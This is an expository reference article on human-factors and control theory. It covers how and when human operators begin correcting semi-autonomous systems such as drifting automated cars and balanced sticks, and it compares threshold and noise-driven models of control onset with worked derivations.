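# When human operators begin intervening in semi-autonomous systems: threshold and stochastic models of control onset

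## What it means for an operator to begin intervening

Automation now steers cars, flies aircraft and runs industrial plants while a person looks on. That person is an *operator*, someone who controls a system, or supervises its automation, and can correct it. Most of the time, a supervising operator rightly does nothing. When the automation goes wrong, a great deal depends on when the operator intervenes. Researchers in control engineering, psychology and traffic safety have built competing models of what determines that timing.

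In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) used a driving simulator to study when drivers take control of a car that is steering itself round a bend. The car moved at 8 metres per second on a road 3 metres wide, and the driver had to make sure it stayed within the road edges. The driver could take control at any time by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. Six seconds into some of the trials, the experimenters added a small constant error to the rate at which the car turned, with no warning light or tone. If the driver did nothing, the car would leave the road 4.7 seconds later in one version and 9.6 seconds later in a gentler one. At first the driver could see almost nothing wrong, and then the car was only a little off its line, as cars often are.

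The *control error* is the gap between where the car is and where the driver wants it or, in another task, perhaps the tilt of a stick. *Control onset* is the moment when a passive operator begins a correction, here by pulling the paddle, and the *action point* is the size of the control error at that moment. A drift that begins without warning is a *silent failure*. The automation may instead signal the operator to resume control, which is called a *takeover request*. In either case, the operator's *time budget* runs from the failure or the request to the moment after which harm is unavoidable. Mole and colleagues treat a takeover with less than half a second left before the road edge as too late, so the 4.7-second drift gives a time budget of about 4.2 seconds.

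Studies define the start of an intervention differently, so it helps to check what each one measured. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, counts the time budget only from the takeover request. It ends the driver's takeover time at the first conscious input, which studies usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10 percent. By this definition, a driver who has only put both hands back on the wheel has not yet reached control onset.

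Missing warnings are common on real roads. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the lane-detection status on the dashboards of 13 production models with the confidence of a separate camera system watching the same road. It estimated that the dashboards reported a lost lane in only 47 percent of the seconds when the markings were hard to perceive. In half of the episodes of low camera confidence, they never reported one. When the dashboard gave no warning and the driver was not steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60 percent more over the next three seconds than when both systems detected the lane. The recordings come from a collection of difficult driving, so everyday rates should be lower. The position readings come from the same camera whose confidence was low, so some of the extra variation may be measurement error, although the gap was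 just as large on clear markings. More variation also does not mean that the system had failed, but in these moments a driver would have to notice the need to act without the dashboard's help.

A request can also come too late to be much use to a driver who waits for it. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued their requests on average about half a second before leaving the lane, while drivers typically take 2.72 seconds to react.

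### Why waiting gets more expensive

A system is unstable, in the sense that matters here, if a small deviation grows by itself until someone corrects it. In the simplest case the deviation θ grows at a rate proportional to its own size, dθ/dt = θ/τ, which gives

θ(t) = θ0·exp(t/τ),

where θ0 is the deviation at the start and τ is a time constant that belongs to the system. Zgonnikov, Lubashevsky and colleagues (2014), in *To react or not to react?*, use this law for a stick on a computer screen that falls without inertia, as if through treacle. A large τ means a slow fall. (A remark in their paper has this the wrong way round, but the equation is clear, and so are their settings: 0.7 for the slow stick and 0.3 for the fast one.)

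Suppose the slow stick leans by 1 degree and τ is 0.7 seconds. After 0.7 seconds of waiting it leans by 2.7 degrees, after 1.4 seconds by 7.4, and after 2.1 seconds by 20. Each delay of length τ multiplies the lean by about 2.7, so the first delay adds less than 2 degrees and the third adds almost 13. The fast stick goes through the same sequence in 0.9 seconds.

The same formula gives the time budget. If the operator cannot recover the stick beyond some angle θmax, the budget is τ·ln(θmax/θ0). With a limit of 20 degrees and a start at 1 degree, that is about 3τ, or 2.1 seconds. Detecting the tilt at half a degree instead would add only 0.7τ, about half a second, whereas slowing the system down enough to double τ would double the whole budget. A reaction delay of a fifth of a second lets the error grow by a third on the slow stick and nearly doubles it on the fast one.

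Some drifts grow more slowly than exponentially. In the simulator used by Mole and colleagues, the error in the turning rate was constant, so the car's heading error grew in proportion to time and its sideways displacement grew roughly with the square of time. Waiting twice as long made the displacement about four times as large. Delay still makes the error worse, but less sharply than under exponential growth, so numbers from falling sticks need some care when applied to drifting cars.

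### Why people correct in bursts

Although errors can grow quickly, people mostly wait, make a short correction, and wait again. This pattern is called *intermittent control*. Engineers noticed it early. In a 1947 recording of a gunner aiming a turret, the handle stands still for much of the time. *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* (Markkula, Boer and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern in simulated driving. The drivers' steering was better described as a series of separate adjustments than as continuous control, both in routine lane-keeping and in a demanding task near the car's limits.

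A passive operator may well be watching closely. Gawthrop, Gollee and Loram (2014), in *Intermittent Control in Man and Machine*, describe one model of this behaviour as "continuous attention with intermittent action". They also distinguish corrections that start at regular intervals from corrections triggered by events, and they interpret the evidence on human control as favouring event-triggered corrections.

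Reaction delay gives people one reason to wait. Operators respond to what they saw a moment ago, so one who corrects without pause keeps pushing against a tilt that the last push may already have removed. The stick overshoots, the operator pushes back too late again, and the swings can grow, which engineers call delay-induced instability. Pausing lets the operator see the effect of one correction before starting the next. *A Model of Postural Control in Quiet Standing* applies this idea to a standing body, which feedback keeps upright robustly by switching on and off under well-chosen conditions, even when the corrections are weak.

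Pausing is sometimes useful because a pendulum with inertia can swing back towards upright for a while without being pushed. *Learning an Intermittent Control Strategy for Postural Balancing* describes a form of control that switches the muscles off during these periods. This does not fully explain pausing, because nearly everyone who balanced the virtual stick of Zgonnikov and colleagues still paused, even though that stick has no inertia and never comes back by itself.

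Noise is another reason not to correct every error. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* lists uncertain senses and unsteady movements, along with delay, among the things that make balancing hard. A very small error may be only a misreading, and an imprecise correction can make matters worse. Effort is also a factor. A person could avoid the trouble with delay by holding opposed muscles stiff, but according to *State-space intermittent feedback stabilization of a dual balancing task*, that strategy forces a trade-off between errors and energy. Intermittent control may also save mental effort. In *Intermittent Active Inference*, a controller that makes a new plan only when events depart from its prediction frees resources for other work.

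Waiting is often the better policy for small errors, so an operator who sees an error and leaves it alone has not necessarily lapsed. Waiting becomes a problem when the error grows too large to leave alone and the operator still does not intervene.

### When, how well, and whether at all

Discussions of human intervention often conflate whether an operator acts, when, and how well. Zgonnikov and colleagues separate timing from quality as "when-to-react" and "how-to-react", and the lane-drift experiment supports this distinction. On nine occasions a driver took control before the road edge but still left the road. An added memory task, in which drivers listened for target letters, made them take over slightly later. It also made their first steering movement about 12 percent smaller for the same remaining margin, which the later start alone cannot explain.

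A missing intervention is harder to interpret than a late one. In about 14 percent of the trials that Mole and colleagues analysed, the driver had not acted by the time the trial ended. These were gentle drifts and the car was still on the road, so the drivers may have been about to act or may have noticed nothing, and the recording looks the same in both cases. The difference matters because a slow operator needs more time, while an unaware one needs a warning. Crash counts are even more ambiguous. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulated car silently follows a path into the side of a motorcycle, and a collision could mean that the driver steered late, steered badly or did not steer.

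Threshold and stochastic models are rival accounts of when an operator intervenes. In a threshold model, the operator has a limit in mind, perhaps unknowingly, and acts when the control error crosses it. Action points should then cluster around the limit, with any scatter caused by noise in the comparison. In a stochastic model, chance is part of the decision itself. Either random fluctuation prompts a hesitating operator to act, more readily as the error grows, or noisy evidence of a need to act accumulates until it is sufficient. An operator who meets the same drift twice would then act at different moments, and no particular size of error would mark the point of response. The models differ most clearly over a small, persistent error, which a driver with a fixed limit could tolerate indefinitely but a driver who fits the stochastic model would eventually correct.

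Whichever is right, safety depends on the share of control onsets that come after the time budget has run out, and an average is a poor guide to that share. Liang and colleagues report mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with distributions that are typically right-skewed, so most responses are close together and a minority come much later. A budget that suits the mean driver is too short for that minority. The memory task cut the drivers' average safety margin by only about a tenth of a second and widened the spread by about 10 percent, but in the fitted model of Mole and colleagues, it raised the chance of acting too late from 1.3 percent to 4.4 percent for a drift that leaves 2 seconds to the road edge.

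Exponential error growth makes the tail of long delays matter even more, because acting late increases the error by more than acting equally early reduces it. An operator who acts one τ early half the time and one τ late the other half has the same average delay as a perfectly regular operator, but the average error at control onset is 54 percent larger.

The slow tail does not come only from slow drivers. Mole and colleagues attribute about 61 percent of the spread in their predictions to variation within the same driver from trial to trial, and about 35 percent to differences between drivers. These shares are rough because the analysis included only 19 drivers, most of them young. If they are anywhere near right, screening out slow drivers would leave most of the problem in place.

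### Controlling and supervising

Someone balancing a stick and someone watching a car steer itself both wait before acting, but their roles differ. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) presents definitions agreed on by a working group from Europe, North America and Japan. A driver *in the loop* has physical control of the vehicle and monitors the situation. A driver *on the loop* monitors without physical control. A driver *out of the loop* is not monitoring, with or without physical control. The group treats these states as parts of a continuum, and its definition of monitoring requires the driver to understand how the situation will develop, not just watch the road.

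A person balancing a stick is in the control loop, making many corrections a minute, seeing the result of each one, and knowing that nothing else will catch the stick. A supervisor has no recent correction to learn from and must also judge whether the automation is about to correct the problem itself. Level 2 partial automation puts drivers in this supervisory role, because the car steers and controls its speed while the driver remains responsible for watching it.

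The change of role seems to slow people down. Merat and colleagues trace this finding to aviation research of the 1970s and 1980s, in which pilots outside the manual loop were slower to detect a change in how the aircraft responded and recovered less well from it. Mole and colleagues cite a similar result for cars, where drivers reacted later to a silent cruise control failure than when driving by hand. Distraction makes the delay worse. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) describes an experiment in which drivers busy with another task responded more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures and strayed from the lane more often.

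Much of the theory of control onset comes from operators who are actively controlling the system, and the assumption that it also applies to supervisors needs testing. Goodridge, Billington and colleagues (2021) set out to test it in *Threshold versus Accumulator Frameworks of Manual Steering and Automation Takeover Initiation*. They compared two explanations, that drivers act when error reaches a fixed limit or when enough error has added up over time, first in 20 drivers who steered by hand and then in 50 who supervised failing automation.

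Even simulator studies of supervision may overstate how quickly supervisors respond. In the lane-drift experiment, every trial contained a fault of some size, and each driver completed 192 trials. The motorcycle study warned participants that the automation might cause a collision. Ordinary drivers have had no such practice or warning, and Mole and colleagues cite an estimate from research on takeover requests that surprise alone adds about a second to the response.

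## Theory: operators who act when the error crosses a threshold

Threshold models go back to 1940s studies of people aiming guns and following targets. Although the engineer Arnold Tustin recorded the turret gunner's idle handle, he described the gunner mathematically as a continuous feedback mechanism. The psychologist Kenneth Craik was more interested in the pauses. Gawthrop, Loram and colleagues (2014), in *Intermittent control models of human standing*, quote Craik's view that corrections have "a predetermined time pattern" and are "triggered off" as a whole. On this view, an operator chooses when to start a correction but does not adjust it once it has begun.

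In *event-driven control*, a correction starts when an event occurs, usually an error signal crossing a threshold, rather than at a time set by a clock. Markkula and colleagues note that most models of intermittent control rely on an error threshold, a minimum pause between corrections, or both.

Continuous models remained popular because they fitted much of the data. An influential one, published by Kleinman, Baron and Levison in 1970, contains no pauses. Gawthrop and colleagues argue that a good fit is weaker evidence of continuous control than it seems, because an event-driven controller facing smooth disturbances behaves almost exactly like a continuous one.

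### An event-driven model, step by step

*Intermittent control* (Gawthrop, Loram and colleagues, 2011) combined these ideas in a general model of human control, which Gawthrop and colleagues later extended to systems with many inputs and outputs. The model is easiest to follow with one variable, using the stick that falls as if through treacle. With the operator's correction u added, the lean θ obeys dθ/dt = θ/τ + u.

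The operator never knows the lean exactly, so the model starts with an *observer*, which is a running estimate θ̂ of the lean:

dθ̂/dt = θ̂/τ + u + L(y − θ̂).

Here y is the lean as the operator sees it. The estimate follows the stick's expected motion, and the last term corrects it towards y. A large gain L makes the estimate catch up faster after a disturbance, but also lets in more sensory noise.

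To make up for the reaction delay Δ, the model computes a *prediction* by multiplying the estimate by exp(Δ/τ) and adding the effect of any corrections the operator made during the delay.

When a correction begins, the model copies the prediction into an internal plan θh, which then runs by itself:

dθh/dt = (1/τ − k)θh, with u = −kθh.

The gain k is larger than 1/τ, so the planned lean shrinks to zero. The hand follows the plan without further feedback, which engineers call an open-loop correction. If nothing disturbs the stick and the prediction was right, the stick comes upright just as it would under continuous control.

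The observer keeps running in the meantime, and a new correction starts when the estimate has drifted far enough from the plan:

|θh − θ̂| ≥ q.

The threshold q therefore applies to the gap between the actual course and the planned one. That gap can be small while the lean is still large, so an operator halfway through a good correction has no reason to start another. For a passive operator, whose last correction has died away, the planned course is zero, so the gap equals the control error and the rule becomes an ordinary threshold on that error.

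The last ingredient is a *refractory period*, a minimum interval between the start of one correction and the start of the next. The idea comes from experiments M. A. Vince published in 1948, in which people sometimes took longer to react to the second of two signals than to the first. Gawthrop and colleagues reproduce the effect with a minimum interval of half a second. When their simulated target jumps away and returns 0.2 seconds later, the response to the return doesn't start until the half second has passed, so the movement lasts as long as if the target had stayed away for half a second. The refractory period may exist because the brain can compute only one correction at a time.

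In another simulation, the controlled system is unstable and the target moves once. The event-driven controller responds immediately and needs no second correction, whereas a controller that acts every half second responds 0.4 seconds later. A steady push then triggers repeated corrections until the observer has estimated its strength. Raising the threshold means fewer corrections but less accurate control.

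The operator also does not have to watch all the time. In a variant of the model, shutting off vision for 0.1 seconds after each correction makes little difference, but shutting it off for 0.5 seconds makes control poor.

These simulations show that the model can produce a wide range of behavior. With the threshold at zero, it corrects at regular intervals. With a small threshold and large disturbances, the intervals are nearly regular, because each new correction starts as soon as the refractory period allows. The model is therefore hard to refute from a recording of movements alone, since neither evenly spaced corrections nor a smooth trace rules out a threshold.

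### A limit of perception or a choice

An operator might leave a small error alone because they can't detect it, or because they detect it but decide it isn't worth correcting. Engineers call a range of errors that produces no response a deadzone, and a *sensory deadzone* is one that comes from the limits of the senses.

Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023), in *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, use both readings of the threshold in one model. Their 31 subjects balanced a 90-centimetre stick on a cart by sliding the cart along a one-metre rail. In the model, the subject responds to the stick's angle or angular velocity only when it exceeds a sensory threshold. The threshold for the cart's position instead marks a "convenient zone", the middle 30 centimetres of the rail, where the subject can see the cart's position but has no need to change it. The cart spent 83 percent of the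 balancing time in this zone.

The best-fitting sensory threshold for angle was about 0.05 degrees. For angular velocity, the average was 0.25 degrees per second among people who had first used the device that day and 0.05 among those who had practised for 15 weeks. Practice may therefore sharpen people's senses or improve how they use them. However, the search covered angle thresholds only up to 0.1 degrees, so it could not have shown that people tolerated a larger lean, such as half a degree. Sensory deadzones can also be much larger when the lean is hard to see. Nagy and colleagues cite 0.75 to 3.5 degrees for a stick balanced on a fingertip and leaning towards or away from the person.

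Models of standing divide in the same way. One version of the model in *A Model of Postural Control in Quiet Standing* has a small dead zone around upright, which represents the limited sensitivity of the body's sensors. It makes the simulated sway look more like human sway without changing the model's stability. The model in *Exploring the Contribution of Proprioceptive Reflexes to Balance Control in Perturbed Standing* makes no correction while its centre of mass is well inside the area covered by its feet, because a body in that position is already balanced. This dead zone does not represent a limit of perception. Near the edge of the area, the corrections get stronger gradually, so a researcher studying an operator like this would have to decide what size of correction counts as control onset.

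A sensory limit is hard to reduce to a single number, because the body can correct errors that the person does not consciously perceive. Simoneau, Nooristani and Blouin (2025), in *Balance control threshold to vestibular stimuli*, passed weak currents behind the ears of ten standing people, which gives the balance system a false signal that the head is moving. The people who were asked did not notice the weakest current at slow rhythms, but their bodies still swayed in time with it. *Unperceived motor actions of the balance system interfere with the causal attribution* describes people who were pushed slowly while balancing and mostly reported the opposite direction, apparently because they felt their own correction.

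The threshold that Simoneau and colleagues measured also varied, from 0.09 to 0.57 milliamps, rising with the strength of the stimulus and falling with its frequency. They defined it as the current that shifts the sideways force on the ground by one standard deviation of its normal fluctuation. Unlike standing, which is largely automatic, taking over from a machine is usually deliberate, so a driver is unlikely to pull a paddle in response to something unnoticed.

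In routine driving, tolerance seems to matter far more than perception. Markkula (2014), in *Modeling driver control behavior in both routine and near-accident driving*, points out that models of near-accidents use detection thresholds, the smallest signals a driver can discern, while models of routine driving use thresholds that are orders of magnitude higher. The routine driver has seen the gap closing but puts off braking to save effort. A display that magnifies the error would help an operator who cannot see it, but an operator who tolerates it needs a reason to act sooner.

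### Switching on angle and speed together

The size of the error alone doesn't show whether the error is growing or shrinking. A stick leaning 2 degrees may need no help if it is swinging back towards upright, but it needs help at once if it is falling. State-dependent switching therefore uses both the angle θ and the angular velocity ω.

*Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* gives equations for a half-metre stick on a cart. By these equations, when nobody pushes the cart, the stick coasts to a stop exactly upright if its speed back toward upright, in degrees per second, is 6.3 times its lean in degrees. At a lean of 2 degrees, that speed is about 12.5 degrees per second. From the same lean, a stick moving at 5 degrees per second stops short and falls back to the side it came from, while one moving at 20 degrees per second passes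 upright and falls to the other side.

The controller exploits this by switching off whenever

θ(ω − aθ) < 0,

where a is zero or negative. With a at zero, control is off whenever the stick is moving towards upright. Making a more negative narrows the off region, so that control stays on unless the stick is returning fast enough. The rule uses the angle and velocity as they were one reaction delay earlier, about 0.2 seconds in the standing model. In the language of *State-space intermittent feedback stabilization of a dual balancing task*, the operator waits while the stick is in a safe region and acts when it enters an unsafe one. The correction does not have to bring the stick upright. It only has to put the stick on a course from which it will coast most of the way by itself.

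This rule contains no noise, but the angle at control onset can still vary widely from one correction to the next because the velocity varies. If the stick swings past upright, for example, the condition for acting is met at an angle of zero. A researcher who recorded only the angle might mistake this variation for randomness in the operator.

The treacle stick never swings back by itself, so this controller would never switch off. The pauses seen with that stick must therefore come from a threshold on the angle or from something else.

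A further objection applies to standing. The model switches active control off completely between corrections, whereas the model of Gawthrop and colleagues keeps an open-loop correction running. The two produce sway that is hard to tell apart once noise is added. Gawthrop and colleagues point to muscle recordings, in which all the muscles that cross the ankle are extremely rarely off at once. Although they are comparing a rival model with their own, the recordings are direct evidence against complete muscle inactivity. The evidence against the switching rule itself is much weaker, since a version with some background muscle activity could still use it.

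### A threshold for braking

Drivers who follow another car can judge the danger by *looming*, the rate at which the car ahead grows in view relative to its size. Looming is roughly the inverse of the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 2015, Seppelt and Lee proposed a threshold rule for drivers whose adaptive cruise control, a system that keeps the distance to the car ahead, fails silently. As Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019) describe it in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, the driver starts braking 1.5 seconds after the time to collision falls to 4 seconds, which corresponds to looming of 0.25 per second.

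A scenario that Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues used illustrates the rule. Two cars travel at 100 kilometres per hour, 2.5 seconds apart. The lead car brakes steadily, but the car behind keeps its speed because its cruise control fails.

| Braking of the lead car | Time to collision reaches 4 s after | Driver brakes after | Time to collision at control onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s² | 4.5 s | 6.0 s | 1.7 s |
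| 3.5 m/s² | 3.5 s | 5.0 s | 1.5 s |
| 4.5 m/s² | 2.8 s | 4.3 s | 1.4 s |

The driver's reaction time, measured from when the lead car brakes, falls by more than a second and a half as the braking gets harder, even though the threshold and the 1.5-second delay are the same in every row. Under a threshold rule, much of the measured reaction time is the time the situation takes to reach the threshold. The older view treated reaction time as a property of the driver, which might depend on age or alertness. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues compare five simulator studies of manual driving that support the broader point that reaction time depends on the situation. Average reaction times ranged from 1.04 seconds, where the lead car suddenly became much slower at close range, to 3.32 seconds, where it started 5 seconds ahead.

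The action point also shifts because looming keeps growing during the delay, from 0.25 per second when the rule is triggered to between about 0.6 and 0.7 when the driver brakes. A researcher who mistook the value at braking for the driver's threshold would overestimate the threshold by more than a factor of two, and would wrongly conclude that drivers tolerate more danger when the car ahead brakes harder.

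Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues note that the rule gives only an average reaction time for each situation, with no spread around it, and does not cover manual driving. Its averages were also very close to those of two alternative models in which drivers accumulate evidence, so average reaction times would do little to distinguish the three.

### What a threshold predicts for action points

The spread of action points should be more informative than their average, and each version of the theory predicts a different spread. The treacle stick is the simplest case. If the operator acts the instant the lean reaches a fixed threshold θc, every action point equals θc and the distribution is a single spike.

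Suppose instead that the threshold varies slightly between falls, with Gaussian noise around θc, but stays fixed during each fall. Action points then form a bell curve centred on θc, as wide as the noise. If the noise fluctuates from moment to moment, the operator acts the first time the noisy reading exceeds the threshold. This tends to happen early, especially when the stick falls slowly, because there is more time for a chance crossing.

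A delay changes the shape. Let the threshold be exactly fixed, and let the operator respond after a delay D. The stick keeps falling meanwhile, so the action point is

θA = θc·exp(D/τ).

Taking logarithms gives ln θA = ln θc + D/τ. If D is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, then ln θA is also normal, with mean ln θc + μ/τ and standard deviation s/τ. This means θA has a *lognormal* distribution, which has a long right tail because acting late by a given amount increases the lean more than acting early by the same amount reduces it.

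The following numbers are this reference's own calculation and do not come from a published experiment. Take θc = 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), τ = 0.3 seconds, a mean delay of 0.3 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. The median action point is

0.05 × exp(0.3/0.3) ≈ 0.14 radians,

nearly three times the threshold. The 99th percentile of the delay is 0.3 + 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.533 seconds, so the 99th percentile of the action point is

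0.05 × exp(0.533/0.3) ≈ 0.30 radians,

or about 17 degrees. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put action points above 0.30 radians less than a tenth as often. Yet this operator has a perfectly fixed threshold and delays that are symmetrical around their mean.

The skew comes from how the error grows, so it changes with the system. On the slow stick, where τ is 0.7 seconds, the same operator has a median action point of 0.077 radians and a 99th percentile of 0.107, and the distribution is much closer to symmetrical. In the lane-drift experiment of Mole and colleagues, a normally distributed delay would give a bell curve for the steadily growing heading error and a slightly skewed curve for sideways displacement. By contrast, looming at a constant closing speed rises faster than exponentially, so the tail should be longer still.

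A skewed distribution of action points is therefore compatible with a threshold, but it does not confirm one, because operators who accumulate evidence can also produce a long right tail. Comparing sticks of different speeds gives a sharper test. If an operator has the same threshold and the same spread of delays on a fast stick and a slow one, the standard deviation of ln θA should be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as large on the fast stick. Almost no action points should fall below θc on either stick. Operators may react more quickly when the stick falls faster, so an experimenter would need to measure the delay separately, for example by making the stick jump to an angle well past any plausible threshold.

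## Theory: operators whose action is triggered by noise

In noise-driven models, a passive operator might begin a correction at any moment, and a larger error only makes this more likely.

The *hazard rate* h is the probability per unit of time that control onset happens now, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard of 2 per second, an operator who is still waiting has about a 2 percent chance of acting in the next hundredth of a second. The probability that the operator is still waiting at time t is exp(−∫h dt), where the integral runs from the start of the wait to t.

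### The simplest noise-driven operator

The derivations in this part are this reference's own. Let the hazard be proportional to the lean of the treacle stick, h = kθ, so that doubling the lean doubles the chance of acting in the next instant. As long as nobody corrects it, the stick obeys dθ/dt = θ/τ. Then:

P(still waiting at time t) = exp(−∫kθ dt)

θ dt = τ dθ, so ∫kθ dt = kτ(θ − θ0)

P(Θ exceeds x) = exp[−kτ(x − θ0)]

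Here Θ is the action point and θ0 is the starting lean. The distribution is exponential, so small action points are the most common, and the operator will on average let the stick lean a further 1/(kτ) before acting, however far it has already leaned.

Suppose k is 33.3 per second per radian. Before intervening, the operator lets the lean grow by an average of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) on the fast stick, where τ is 0.3 seconds, and 0.043 radians (2.5 degrees) on the slow stick, where τ is 0.7 seconds. If each fall starts at 1 degree and the operator cannot recover the stick beyond 20 degrees, control onset comes too late in 3.6 percent of fast falls and about 1 in 2,300 slow ones. Slowing the fall by a little more than half therefore makes this operator lose the stick about 80 times less often.

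Now let the hazard be a constant λ, whatever the size of the error. A supervisor who looks up from a phone at random moments, and corrects whatever error is there, would behave like this. The stick takes a time τ·ln(x/θ0) to reach a lean of x, so

P(Θ exceeds x) = exp[−λτ·ln(x/θ0)] = (x/θ0)^(−λτ),

which is a power law with exponent λτ. Power laws have much heavier tails than exponential distributions. With λ at 2 per second, the lean grows tenfold before the operator acts in 25 percent of fast falls and 4 percent of slow ones. When λτ is 1 or less, as it is here on the fast stick, the action point has no finite average. An experimenter who kept recording falls would see the average climb without settling, until the stick hit the ground often enough to cap it.

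These results complicate the use of fast and slow sticks to test for a threshold. A threshold operator with a variable delay should show about 2.3 times as much spread in ln θA on the fast stick as on the slow one. If the hazard is proportional to the error and falls start near zero, the spread is the same on both sticks, because only the scale of the distribution changes. But a constant hazard also gives a ratio of about 2.3. To distinguish it from a threshold, an experimenter would have to look at the smallest action points, which stop at θc for a threshold operator but extend down to θ0 under a constant hazard.

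The models also differ when the error does not grow exponentially. If the stick stayed at half a degree, the operator with h = kθ would correct it after 3.4 seconds on average, whereas an operator with a threshold of one degree never would. If the error grows from zero at a steady rate g, like the heading error of a drifting car, the same hazard gives P(Θ exceeds x) = exp(−kx²/2g), so doubling the drift rate makes the action points about 41 percent larger.

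A threshold is the extreme case of a hazard that rises steeply with the error. Suppose the hazard is h = (1/τ)(θ/θc)^n, where θ is the error and n sets how steeply the hazard rises. With n at 1, the middle 98 percent of action points lie between 0.01 and 4.6 times θc. With n at 10, they lie between about 0.8 and 1.5 times θc, and as n grows further they converge on θc. The practical question is therefore how steeply the chance of acting rises with the error, and the published noise-driven models differ in this respect.

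### A hand at rest until noise releases it

Zgonnikov and colleagues' 2014 model centres on how the operator moves the base of the stick. The base is a cart on the screen, and the operator sets its velocity v with a computer mouse. Moving the cart in the direction of the lean brings the stick upright, so the lean angle θ obeys dθ/dt = θ/τ − v/l, where l is the length of the stick.

During a correction, the operator accelerates the cart in proportion to the lean and slows it in proportion to its speed:

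dv/dt = αlθ − βv.

The constants α and β come from minimising a cost that penalises leaning, cart speed and abrupt changes of speed, which gives α = β²/2. By itself this equation describes an operator who never pauses. To produce pauses, Zgonnikov and colleagues multiply the right-hand side by a factor Ω(v) and add a small random force:

dv/dt = Ω(v)(αlθ − βv) + εζ(t), with Ω(v) = v²/(v² + η²).

Here ζ(t) is white noise, a random push that is independent from one instant to the next, ε is its strength, and η is a reference speed. When the hand moves much faster than η, Ω is close to 1 and the correction runs normally. When the hand moves at a tenth of η, Ω is about 0.01 and the correction has almost no effect. Ω represents the operator's reluctance to intervene before it is necessary.

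Without noise, the operator never acts. A resting hand has v = 0, so Ω and the acceleration are both 0 however far the stick leans, and the stick falls all the way.

Near rest, Ω is roughly v²/η², so the acceleration is roughly (αlθ/η²)v². This is zero when the hand is still, so noise has to start the movement. Since v² is positive for either sign of v, the acceleration always points towards the side the stick leans to. A random twitch away from that side dies out, while a twitch towards it grows until the hand is in full motion. The larger the lean, the smaller the twitch needed. If the lean were held fixed, the operator's average wait would be inversely proportional to the lean raised to the power 2/3, by this report's estimate, so an eight times larger lean would cut the wait to a quarter. The model therefore falls between a constant hazard and one proportional to the lean.

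Up to a point, more noise makes this operator safer by reducing how far the stick swings before each correction. Zgonnikov and colleagues interpret the noise level, ε, as the strength of the wish to act relative to the resistance to change. In their simulations, which use dimensionless variables, the swings are very large at an ε of 0.001. At 0.13 they are far smaller, but the pattern is the same. The pauses begin to disappear around 0.8, and at 2.0 the movement is mostly random. Zgonnikov and colleagues suggest that people learning the task may be adjusting ε to find a level that keeps the stick up without too much effort.

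The simulated action points have an exponential tail, close to what Zgonnikov and colleagues recorded from ten people. But each simulated correction lasts about the same time regardless of the lean, which the paper calls unrealistic, and the model produces too few short pauses.

The model also leaves out reaction delay. Zgonnikov and colleagues justify this by noting that a delay only makes the swings larger, and that this effect is minor as long as the delay is short compared with τ. *Complexity of human response delay in intermittent control* (Suzuki, Lubashevsky and Zgonnikov, 2018) measured how long people took to respond when a hidden stick came into view on an unpredictable side. Average delays were about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, which is at least as long as τ for the fast stick, so the delay is not short in that case. A typical person's delay also varied from trial to trial by a third to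 a half of its average.

Such delays weaken one argument for noise-driven control. Zgonnikov and colleagues reason that a noisy threshold should produce a bell curve of action points, so they count an exponential tail as evidence against a noisy threshold. But a fixed threshold with a variable delay also produces a long tail. If the delay has a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, as in the earlier example, the 99th percentile of action points on the fast stick is 2.2 times the median. For an exponential distribution that starts near zero, the ratio is 6.6, and a threshold operator would need a standard deviation of about 0.24 seconds to match it. Most of the people Suzuki and colleagues tested had standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. Variable delay could therefore explain part of an exponential tail, but probably not all of it, and it does not explain action points close to zero.

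### Waiting and acting as two valleys

In the Ω(v) model, the noise that stands for indecision pushes directly on the hand. Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky (2014), in *Bistable dynamics of control activation in human intermittent control*, give the decision a variable of its own, ξ. It is near 0 when the operator is waiting and near 1 when the operator is acting, and it switches the correction on and off:

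dv/dt = αlθξ − βv.

The variable ξ behaves like a ball in a landscape with two valleys, "wait" at 0 and "act" at 1, and a ridge between them. Physicists call this a double-well potential. The height of the landscape is

H = 3ξ⁴ − 4(1 + a)ξ³ + 6aξ² + 1 − a, with a = 1/(1 + (θ/θs)²),

where θs is the lean at which the two valleys are equally deep. The number a is also the position of the ridge. It starts at 1 when the stick is upright and slides towards 0 as the lean grows, so the landscape tilts from "wait" towards "act". Putting numbers into the equation gives the following heights:

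| Lean | Floor of "wait" | Floor of "act" | Climb from "wait" to the ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 θs | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| θs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 2 θs | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.014 |
| 3 θs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The barrier to leaving "wait" shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. Without noise, an operator who starts at ξ = 0 stays there at any lean, as in the Ω(v) model. Noise eventually pushes the operator over the barrier, and this happens sooner when the barrier is lower.

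The motion of ξ follows a Langevin equation, an equation of motion that combines a regular force with a random one:

τξ·dξ/dt = −∂H/∂ξ + √(εH)·ζ(t).

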